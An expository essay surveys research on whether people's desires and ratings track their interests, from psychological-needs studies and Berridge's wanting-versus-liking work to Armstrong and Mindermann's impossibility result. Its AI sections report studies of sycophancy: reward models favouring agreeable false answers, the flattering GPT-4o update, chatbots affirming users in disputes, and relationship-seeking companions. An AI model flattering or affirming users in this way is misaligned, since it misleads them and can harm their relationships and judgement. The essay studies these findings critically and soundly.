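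The second study involved 1,051 university students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. The researchers used half of the sample to build a better scale and the other half to test their hypotheses. This time they measured life satisfaction, vitality (a feeling of energy) and depressive symptoms. They also measured the frustration of each need, such as feeling excluded, separately from its satisfaction.

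The table gives standardized coefficients. A value of 0.36 means that a student one standard deviation higher on that need was 0.36 standard deviations higher on the outcome, with the other needs held equal.

| Need | Study 1: satisfaction and well-being | Study 2: satisfaction and life satisfaction | Study 2: satisfaction and vitality | Study 2: frustration and depressive symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
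| Autonomy | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Relatedness | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Competence | 0.41 | Not significant | 0.42 | 0.17 |

If people gained only from satisfying needs they cared about, these links would be stronger among students who cared more about those needs. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in either study. They estimated the difference at 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence in the first study, and at 0.07, −0.04 and 0.01, respectively, in the second.

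That fits the theory but doesn't rule out a modest effect of desire. The estimate of 0.07 had a p value of 0.09, which implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.15. If the link between autonomy and well-being were 0.4 for a student with average desire for autonomy, then at the top of that interval it would be 0.55 for a student one standard deviation above average in desire and 0.25 for a student one below. Even then, the student who wanted autonomy less would benefit from it.

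A bigger problem is that hardly anyone in the first study was indifferent to these needs. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Belgian students rated the importance of relatedness at 4.68 on average, and the lowest average for any need in either country was 3.93. The study therefore mostly compares people who care a great deal with people who care slightly less.

The second study has a different weakness. It measured desire by asking students how much they would like certain changes in their lives, such as feeling more accepted by the people they care about. Someone with plenty of close friends and someone who dislikes company could both answer "not at all". Students who already had more autonomy wanted it less (a correlation of −0.34), so a low score often meant that the student had enough.

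People with a dismissive avoidant attachment style would be a better test because they value independence highly and consider close relationships unimportant. Chen and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Mauricio Carvallo and Shira Gabriel in which such people still benefited from relatedness. Other researchers infer the strength of people's motives, for instance from the stories they tell about pictures. Some have found that people with weaker motives benefit less from satisfying the matching need, but still benefit. Results on this question remain inconsistent.

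The four countries have quite different cultures, but everyone in the second study was at a university in a city. Chen and colleagues also dropped some statements about autonomy, including "I feel free to do things my own way", because Chinese students seemed to read them as statements about independence. This makes the comparison between countries fairer, but it means the study tested only the part of autonomy that all four groups understood the same way. The first study measured autonomy less reliably, since the Chinese pupils' answers to its three autonomy questions agreed poorly with one another.

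Researchers have since used the new scale well beyond these students. Heissel, Pietrek and colleagues (2018), in *The Validation of the German Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale*, gave it to 334 adults with an average age of 43. *Basic psychological needs satisfaction* (2025) describes it as arguably the most widely used measure of these needs. But wide use doesn't show whether people who are indifferent to these needs benefit from having them met, and Chen and colleagues recommend studying poorer and less educated groups.

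### Graduates who got what they wanted

*The path taken* (Niemiec, Ryan and Deci, 2009) examined the other prediction, that getting some strongly wanted things does not benefit people. The researchers surveyed 147 graduates of two American colleges one year after graduation and again a year later. The graduates rated how important seven life goals were and how far they had attained each, on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers call personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health "intrinsic" goals because they expect these to satisfy the three needs directly. They call money, fame and an attractive image "extrinsic".

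Graduates who valued a type of goal more tended to report attaining more of it a year later, with coefficients of 0.51 for intrinsic goals and 0.67 for extrinsic ones. Attaining intrinsic goals was associated with more well-being (0.77) and less ill-being (−0.66), a combined measure of anxiety, negative feelings and physical symptoms. But attaining extrinsic goals was unrelated to well-being (0.00) and associated with more ill-being (0.38).

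These figures come from a model that includes both kinds of attainment, so they compare graduates who had attained their intrinsic goals equally but differed in money, fame and image. Fame looks better in the simple correlations, where graduates who reported more of it also reported more life satisfaction (0.20), self-esteem (0.26) and positive feeling (0.33). No extrinsic attainment correlated significantly with any measure of ill-being. If being admired helps a graduate make friends, the model does not count that as a benefit of fame, because it compares her only with people whose intrinsic attainment equals hers.

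The finding on money supports the theory better, since the simple correlation between attaining wealth and life satisfaction was 0.01. But the graduates rated their attainment of wealth at only 2.30 out of 7 on average, and of fame at 2.19. So the study compares people in their twenties who had little money with others who had slightly more, and can't show what happens to people who become rich.

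In the same data, wanting fame was more clearly linked to poor well-being than having it was. Graduates who rated fame as more important in the first survey had more anxiety, negative feeling and physical symptoms in the second, with correlations of about 0.2. The ambition may have made them anxious, or anxious people may hope that admiration will reassure them.

Much of the research on life goals shares this ambiguity. *A meta-analysis of the dark side of the American dream* (Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues, 2022) combined many such studies. Progress Focused's *Choosing intrinsic goals is wiser* (2022) gives the total as 105 studies with 70,110 participants. An emphasis on extrinsic goals correlated with ill-being at 0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in ill-being between people. The meta-analysis covers how much people prioritize these goals, not whether they attain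 them.

*Expanding the Map of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Aspirations Using Network Analysis* reports that, in two samples, people who prioritized financial success had more stress and anxiety and were less satisfied with life. People who prioritized safety had less vitality, but that doesn't mean safety is bad for them. They may well have prioritized it because they lacked it, and some people may care about money for the same reason.

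Following people over time gives slightly stronger evidence. Niemiec and colleagues found that when graduates attained more of their intrinsic goals during the year, their psychological health tended to improve, and that increased satisfaction of the three needs accounted for the association. Hope, Holding and colleagues (2019), in *The path from intrinsic aspirations to subjective well-being*, reached a similar conclusion in a large longitudinal study. Looking at change rules out the possibility that some graduates were simply more cheerful throughout, but something else, such as recovering from an illness, could still have improved goal attainment, need satisfaction and psychological health together. Vansteenkiste, Lens and Deci review experiments in which researchers varied the goals themselves, but those experiments measured learning, achievement and persistence, not whether anyone's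 life went better.

### Overlap between needs and well-being

Deci and Ryan define needs as what people require for growth, integrity and well-being, and researchers test the proposed needs against well-being questionnaires. This is circular if both sets of questions are about the same feelings. In Chen and colleagues' first study, a student scored higher on competence if she felt she could complete difficult tasks. Morris Rosenberg's self-esteem questionnaire includes the statement that she can do things as well as most other people. A confident student will agree with both statements, whatever else is happening in her life. Competence and self-esteem correlated at 0.51, the highest correlation between any need and either outcome in that study. Either overlapping questions or a real need for competence would produce this result.

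Life satisfaction overlaps less, because respondents judge their lives as a whole by their own standards. In the second study, competence did not independently predict life satisfaction. Life-satisfaction scores should, if anything, favour wants, since a person who longs for money and gets it will presumably say her life is closer to what she hoped for. This makes the graduates' near-zero correlation for money more telling. But people who have learned to expect little may also say they are satisfied, as the neglected wife in Tagore's story might have.

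Outcomes that don't depend on people's opinions of their own lives would provide better evidence, and Chen and colleagues mention one study that linked need frustration to a physiological marker of distress. A convincing experiment would recruit people who say they don't care for company, arrange more of it for a randomly chosen half, and compare the two groups' sleep and physical health a year later. None of the studies above did this. They make it plausible that relatedness and autonomy benefit people who don't especially value them, but the evidence is much weaker than that for children's need for vitamin D.

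### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge studies the difference between desire and benefit without questionnaires. He distinguishes "wanting" a reward, which means being drawn to it and working for it, from "liking" it, which means enjoying it. Rats can't describe pleasure, but like human babies, they lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Berridge uses these reactions to measure liking.

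Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues used a toxin to destroy almost all of the dopamine in the parts of rats' brains that process reward. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved if the researchers hadn't fed them. Yet the rats licked their lips as much as normal rats do when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths. In another experiment, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein electrically stimulated rats' hypothalamus, which made the rats eat eagerly. These rats showed no more signs of liking the food than before, and if anything showed more signs of disgust.

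In 1993, Robinson and Berridge proposed that addictive drugs make the dopamine system oversensitive to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as the sight of a lighter. Craving then grows while pleasure stays the same or fades. This agrees with reports from many people with addictions, who, as *Liking as an early and editable draft of long run affective value* (2022) notes, often strongly want drugs they no longer enjoy much.

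The essay *wanting and liking*, written partly for AI safety researchers, puts "wanting" in quotation marks when it means the pull of a reward, to distinguish it from ordinary wanting, which is a conscious desire. A smoker who hopes to quit wants to stop but also "wants" a cigarette. A system that learned only from what she buys would detect the pull of cigarettes but not her desire to quit.

Choices can also misrepresent what people want when no addiction is involved. In the "Less Is More" task, children point at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and they receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often keep pointing at the five, although they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their preferences from the trays they received would wrongly conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

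The research on "wanting" is good evidence that a strong desire can persist even when satisfying it brings no pleasure. It doesn't identify what the person needs instead. Only a hedonist would equate liking with benefit, since an author may be right to finish a book she seldom enjoys writing. Wanting and liking also usually go together, as when a hungry person sits down to dinner. Berridge separated the two with toxins and electrodes, and those experiments don't show how often wanting and liking diverge when someone chooses between two paragraphs of advice.

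### Learning from the brain's rewards

If choices are unreliable, an AI system might learn instead from whatever gives rise to people's desires. The philosopher Patrick Butlin considers this possibility in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* (2021). People value things in many ways, including through choices, conscious judgements, pleasures and unconscious learning processes, and Butlin asks which of these an AI should learn from. His test is whether a life that scored highly by that standard would be good for the person living it.

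He looks most closely at one candidate, the human reward function, which he defines as a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact have positive value, and injury and illness have negative value. Ice cream, books and particular friends don't count, because people have to learn to value them. This function is an attractive candidate because it is more basic than the wants people develop from it through experience, some of which are unfortunate.

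Butlin checks the result against goods that philosophers often propose. A life high in reward would probably include enough food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It could also include knowledge and achievement if, as some psychologists and computer scientists think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding. The reward function then starts to look like a short list of needs, including something close to Deci and Ryan's need for competence.

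Butlin gives three reasons for pessimism:

- The brain has to generate its own reward signals from what it perceives. If those signals are what matter, an electrode could provide a high-reward life.
- Nobody is sure how pleasure relates to reward. If pleasure is the reward, a person could score highly while plugged into Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which supplies pleasant experiences and no real friends or achievements.
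- People seem to learn values through several systems, which may have different reward functions. There may be no single function for an AI to learn, or the whole framework may fit human beings badly.

A hedonist could accept the electrode and the machine, but one who hoped to infer a person's good from her reward function would still face the last problem. Butlin's method also needs the list of goods, which comes from outside the brain, to judge whether a high-reward life would be a good one. Discovering the reward function therefore wouldn't remove the need for a view about welfare. Suppose a scanner showed that answer A gave the woman a stronger reward signal than answer B. It would have measured her response to reading that she was right, and someone would still have to judge how much that response matters compared with having a sister to ring.

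## Evidence on whether ratings of AI answers track users' interests

To check whether ratings track users' interests, researchers need to compare how people rated answers with how good those same answers were for them. Ratings are easy to collect. To estimate how good an answer was for someone, researchers have used proxies such as whether it was true, whether it left the person willing to apologise, how the person felt a few weeks later, and whether they kept control of their own decisions. Each proxy covers only part of a person's interests, and an answer can score well on one and badly on another.

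### Agreement and truth

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), an early study of sycophancy, used truth as its standard. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. They used a language model to list how the two answers in each pair differed, then estimated which differences predicted the rater's choice. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors.

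"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on questions from users who held common misconceptions. The reward model almost always scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher nearly half the time. Human raters also picked the persuasive false answer in a minority of cases.

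For a factual question, truth is a reasonable stand-in for the user's interest, because someone who asks whether a mushroom is edible gains nothing from being agreed with. The models in the study are long out of date, but it is still true that flattery's success rate depends heavily on the alternative. Corrections were much more popular when they came with a good explanation. Truth is a weaker stand-in for the interests of the woman who asks whether she was in the wrong, because her question is partly about fairness.

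### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company explained this in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these clicks useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believed that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, and that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

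Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the new version. The company later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, and because several things changed at once, it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat the withdrawal as further evidence that sycophancy is a predictable result of training on approval. The episode also suggests that people can like individual answers but dislike the model that produces them. Someone who enjoys the first compliment may be sick of them by the twentieth, and a thumbs-up on the first doesn't record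 that. Users disagreed about GPT-4o, though, and some protested when OpenAI later replaced it.

### Sycophantic answers to personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments most similar to the quarrel between the sisters, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48% higher, apparently in percentage points.

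That rate counts only answers that explicitly took a side, which for a typical model was 885 answers, or 29% of the total. Cheng and colleagues also counted the other answers in various ways and report that the models still endorse more than humans do.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. According to the 2025 preprint, the models had to give a verdict without explanation. Random verdicts would have favoured the poster about 50% of the time, so the figure alone can't show whether the models were flattering posters or judging poorly.

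The researchers tested models including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 between March and August 2025. The models' developers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages are best read as a record of 2025. The effects of sycophantic answers on readers are less likely to have changed.

To study that, Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

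The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the affirming reply than after the disapproving one. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| | Imagined dispute, style varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make changes | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
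| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people liked the affirming reply better, but it left them less inclined to make up with the other person. When participants wrote that person a letter, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted some fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one. A warm tone made no difference to these judgements. Participants trusted a reply more if they thought a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had.

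One possible reason is that the affirming replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. In the quarrel, answer A differs from answer B in the same way.

But neither chatbot in the live experiment gave answer B. The researchers instructed one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment therefore compared praise with condemnation, and either could have caused the difference. People may well dislike a chatbot that condemns whatever they have done. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The 2023 experiments on misconceptions suggest that a tactful answer B would do better against answer A than a blunt rebuke does.

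It is also unclear whose interests the experiments measured, because a participant may owe someone an apology without benefiting from making it. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had at least judged that the participant's side was wrong, but in the live conversations nobody knew whether the participant was wrong. Participants had chosen conflicts that resembled ambiguous examples, and some may have been right to feel wronged. Becoming less willing to apologise could be an improvement for a woman whose sister is cruel to her, for example.

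The "dependence" in the title refers largely to the last row of the table, people's willingness to ask the same source again. That willingness is a preference, and it can be healthy, as when people go back to a good doctor. It would count as harm only if the advice was bad for them, which is the question in dispute. The experiments show convincingly that affirmation changes how people judge a conflict and that people rate affirming answers more highly. They support a conclusion about the participants' interests only if repairing the relationship would usually have been good for the participants, which seems likely for most friends and relatives.

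### Advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) asked participants directly how they were doing. The researchers randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to nine conditions. In eight of these, participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. These conditions varied in how cautious the model was, how specific its suggestions were, and whether it had personal information about the participant. In the ninth, participants discussed their hobbies.

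The researchers measured mood and well-being before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants came back. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had.

Talking about a problem lowered people's well-being for a while. Weeks later, they were doing no better or worse than people who had talked about hobbies. Dangerous advice can't explain this, because a filter blocked harmful messages and reviewers judged that only 0.09% of what the model wrote might have been harmful.

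The comparison doesn't show that AI advice is useless, though the result is often taken that way. Everyone in the study had a friendly conversation with a chatbot, so neither group can be compared with people who had none. Twenty minutes is also very little time. Good career advice might take a year to help, and fixing a sleep problem might barely change someone's score on a general questionnaire about well-being. People usually feel less cheerful when thinking about their marriage than about their garden, so the temporary dip isn't a sign of harm either.

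The trial rules out, at least for this kind of conversation, using people's willingness to act on advice as a measure of how much it helps them. Three quarters of people followed the advice, but the researchers could detect no gain over a chat about hobbies. However, when the model had personal information, people both followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher well-being afterwards.

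People don't accept AI advice uncritically. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. Readers can see poor reasoning at once, but the harm from following bad advice usually appears later.

### Conversations that reduce a user's control

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of Claude instead of running an experiment. They judge a person's interests by how much control she has over her own life. An AI conversation "disempowers" her to the extent that it leaves her with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really hers, or actions that don't fit her values. They chose these criteria because any of the three can lead people to do things they later regret.

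A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation counts as severe if the assistant confirms a user's delusion, or if the user hands over most of her decisions. Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 in this way.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant could seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software. Roughly 40% of all conversations were about software.

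The researchers studied ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of disempowerment, and the pattern was similar in every subject area.

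The researchers also picked out conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, then came back expressing regret, with comments like "it wasn't me". These conversations had far fewer thumbs-up than average. But users who had come to believe something false, and sometimes acted on it, rated their conversations above average. Users could mark down a harm once they had noticed it, but a person who has just become convinced that her colleagues are spying on her doesn't think anything has gone wrong.

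The high ratings may have other causes. Many of the flagged conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of messages, and people who dislike an assistant rarely stay that long. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. The classifier is another source of error. Its severity labels were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, and a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human label except "severe".

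### What the reward model learned

Anthropic doesn't simply train on raw clicks, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, for instance by asking the assistant to settle a moral question, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each.

They then used a method called best-of-N, in which the reward model scores N replies and the highest-scoring one is kept. A larger N gives the model's scores more influence on the result. The share of disempowering replies hardly changed in either direction as N grew, whereas it would have risen if the reward model had tended to score those replies higher than others.

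This result is fairly reassuring because users' clicks favored such conversations and the reward model didn't. But the reward model didn't discourage them either, and it sometimes picked a disempowering reply when a better one was available. The test is also noisy because Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering, and it sometimes classified two replies with the same advice differently only because one added a phrase like "but you know best".

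This test's standard conflicts with the one Cheng and colleagues used. Answer A would probably count as disempowering, because it gives the woman a verdict on a moral question instead of helping her reach her own. But telling her she was wrong would count too, and Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot did that. A developer who trained only against sycophancy might replace approving verdicts with disapproving ones. Answer B does well by both standards, although it could still be useless to someone who has already spent a week thinking about her sister's side.

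### Companionship

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues studied what happens when an AI acts like a friend. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which roughly means acting eager for the user's company. More than 3,000 people took part in the randomised trials, and some talked to the model regularly for about a month.

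People liked a moderately relationship-seeking model best. Over the month, they enjoyed it less, while signs of attachment to the AI stayed steady or grew. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as early evidence that people can keep wanting something as they come to like it less, a pattern also seen in addiction research. Sharma and colleagues report no discernible long-term benefit to health or well-being in either this trial or the one by Luettgau and colleagues.

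The lack of benefit seems more telling than the gap between wanting and liking. In many good friendships, excitement also fades as attachment deepens, and people don't take this as a sign of addiction. A friendship is worth keeping because it does the friends some good. If a month of conversation leaves someone attached to an AI but no better off, her attachment isn't evidence that the AI serves her interests.

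Other studies did find benefits. Luettgau and colleagues note that conversations with AI often make people feel better briefly. Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in their paper's title that AI companions reduce loneliness, and Myungsung Kim and colleagues studied social chatbots as a treatment for loneliness and social anxiety. Kim's study was quasi-experimental, meaning people weren't assigned to groups entirely at random, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

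These findings are compatible with the null results, because a person can feel less lonely after each conversation and still be as lonely as before a month later. Even brief relief, such as an hour of comfort on a bad night, is good for a person on any theory of welfare that gives weight to how she feels, provided it doesn't lead to greater harm later.

### Four parts of well-being

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) examines those later harms. It defines "alignment myopia" as training based on what users prefer now, with too little regard for what happens to them later. The paper reviews research on long-term use of AI and sorts it into four facets of well-being.

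| Facet | What users gain at once | What they may lose over time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Less effort, faster work, help with unfamiliar tasks | Critical thinking, memory, creativity and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, social advice, practice for difficult conversations | Social skills, patience with other people, a fair sense of their own part in a conflict |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour, relief from distress | Resilience, and the ability to cope without the AI |
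| Identity and agency | A place to explore who they are without judgement, more confidence | Trust in their own judgement, a sense that their work is theirs |

The middle column lists what a person can notice while rating an answer. Almost everything in the last column builds up over many conversations, and no single answer causes much of it. Even a rater who cared only about her long-term interests would struggle to mark down the one reply out of five hundred that made her slightly worse at handling disagreements with her husband.

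The evidence for the last column is uneven. Denton and colleagues support the loss of expertise with a year-long study of cancer specialists who first became more productive with AI and then gradually lost some of their skill. Their table supports the decline of social skills with a paper whose title is a call for research on "potential" harms. The review gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell which of these losses are large or common.

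It also describes people who benefit in the long run. For users who already have a moderate social network, AI companions can reduce chronic loneliness and improve several aspects of psychological health. Practising a hard conversation with an AI can make someone more confident about having it with a person. The same answer may therefore be good for a user with several close friends and bad for one who uses the AI to avoid making any, and both could well rate it the same.

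Denton and colleagues write that the behaviour training encourages can enable or worsen these harms but isn't their only cause. Other things in users' lives affect them too, which makes it hard to trace a change to a particular feature of a model. For example, an employer who expects twice as much work from staff who use AI can exhaust them however the developer trained the model. And someone who withdraws from her friends while using an AI app may have been withdrawing before she started using it.

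### Where ratings and benefit agree

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer a mode designed for users' well-being, but they accept that training on preferences works well when people can judge success at once. Their examples are following instructions, explaining something clearly and writing code that runs. If a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, the user can see that it does, so her thumbs-up is good evidence that the answer helped her.

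A user's high rating of a correct formula is weaker evidence that the answer served her interests if she needed to learn how to write the formula herself. A student and an accountant might both be delighted with the same answer, but it could leave the student less prepared for an exam. So even for tasks with a right answer, ratings track a person's interests only when the finished task is what she needs.

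Expert raters offer a partial check on personal advice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes two studies, with 210 participants in total, in which experts compared AI advice with the most popular replies on Reddit. The experts ranked the AI advice higher overall and considered it warmer and more effective. This counts against the idea that people like AI advice only because it flatters them. But the experts, like users, were judging text, and they didn't see what happened to anyone who followed the advice. *When AI Gives Advice* also reports that GPT-4o beat the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so the experts may share some of the users' preference for pleasant answers.

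Financial advice can be judged more independently, against the saving and spending that standard economic models recommend. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following AI advice would bring people closer to those recommendations. The advice had weaknesses, such as adjusting spending poorly after a sudden change in income. A Stanford Graduate School of Business article describes simulated users who followed AI advice. Most of those over 30 built up meaningful savings, while around 40% of the real people who had written the prompts had less than $10,000.

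The AI advice in that research often went beyond what people asked for. For example, 83% of answers mentioned keeping some money within easy reach, although only 6% of users had raised the subject. A model trained partly on human approval can therefore still give people useful advice they didn't ask for. These results come from simulations, though, and real people might not stick to the advice. The economic models also assume a particular way to weigh spending now against spending later, which someone who would rather travel at thirty than be rich at seventy could reasonably reject.

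### The size of the gap

Cheng and colleagues' live conversations give a rough idea of how strongly ratings favour flattery. People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated its quality 0.46 points higher than the other group rated theirs. Judging from the margin of error, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the difference is about a third of a standard deviation. A random person from the affirming group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

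That bias is modest, but training can magnify it, just as it magnified the woman's 80%. Suppose people chose the affirming answer over the disapproving one 59% of the time (odds of about 1.45 to 1), and these were the only two answers available. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, a perfectly optimized model would give the affirming answer 68% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would do so more than 97% of the time. Other influences in real training can cancel much of the bias, as they did in the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested.

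The gap is also much wider in some kinds of conversation than in others. It is probably small for most coding and factual questions, where users can check the answer. The evidence for a gap is strongest in conversations about relationships, beliefs about other people and decisions that express a person's values. In these conversations, the AI often just repeats the user's side of the story back to her, and she rates the answer before she sees its consequences. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, no measured trait, such as personality or familiarity with AI, protected people from being swayed. But all the participants were in the United States, and people elsewhere may expect something different from an adviser.

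None of these studies directly measures how well a person's rating of an answer predicts how the answer affects her. Cheng and colleagues recorded ratings and intentions on the same day, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended. Luettgau and colleagues followed people for some weeks, but their main comparison is between groups. To find out for quarrels like the one between the sisters, researchers would have to randomly give people answer A or answer B, record their ratings that evening, and ask them six months later whether they are on speaking terms with the other person and whether they are glad of it.

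## Why comparisons alone cannot separate interests from other influences on choice

The woman who quarrelled with her sister chose answer A, which says she was right, 80% of the time, so a reward model scores A about 1.39 higher than answer B. Part of that gap may exist because A is better for her. The rest is the bias term, the part of a choice that does not come from the chooser's interest. If u is how good an answer is for her and b is everything else that draws her to it, then

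r(A) − r(B) = [u(A) − u(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)] = 1.39

"Bias" is used here as a neutral term for any influence on her choices that has nothing to do with her own good. If she sometimes picked B purely out of fairness to her sister, that motive would belong in b too.

Many pairs of numbers add up to 1.39. Here are three of them:

| Difference in interest | Bias term | What this would mean |
|---|---|---|
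| 1.39 | 0 | A is better for her, and nothing else affects her choice |
| 0 | 1.39 | The answers are equally good for her, and she picks A because agreement is pleasant |
| −0.62 | 2.01 | B is better for her, and without the bias she would choose it 65% of the time |

All three predict that she chooses A 80% of the time, so they fit her record equally well. Asking her again gives the developer a more precise estimate of the total gap but no information about how it divides. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.9 to 1.9 after 100 comparisons and from 1.34 to 1.44 after 10,000.

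Adding more answers doesn't help either, because each new answer adds one gap to measure and two unknowns, its value to her and its pull on her. With ten answers, there are nine independent gaps and eighteen unknown differences.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete record of someone's behaviour would not be enough to separate their interests from other influences on their choices. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which gives the person's goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases.

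The theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. If someone claims that the woman's only goal is to memorise the phone book, her choices can't refute it, because she may have a planner that makes her pick A 80% of the time whatever her goals are.

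That explanation is silly, and scientists normally deal with silly explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. Anyone who has both can work out the behaviour by running the planner on the reward function, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that:

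- She has no goals, and her planner just produces her behaviour.
- Her goal at every moment is to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- Her goal at every moment is to avoid what she does, and she is perfectly irrational.

Each of these needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation would have to include how much she values relief, how much she values her sister, and how far flattery, anger and impatience distort her choices.

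Favouring simpler explanations also can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose she wants peace with her sister and pursues it imperfectly. Reversing both the goal and how she pursues it gives an explanation in which she wants a permanent rift and is systematically bad at getting one. This second explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

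These results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann also don't prove that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue for it with examples such as anchoring, where thinking about an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of human bias would have to include many such details. Even if they are wrong about this, the problem of reversed goals remains.

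Choosing the wrong reward function could have serious consequences. If every reward function is still possible, then whatever an AI system does, its reward under at least one of them will fall short of the best achievable by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

### Normative assumptions

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree, so the theorem can't mean that the task is hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. These "normative assumptions" include beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

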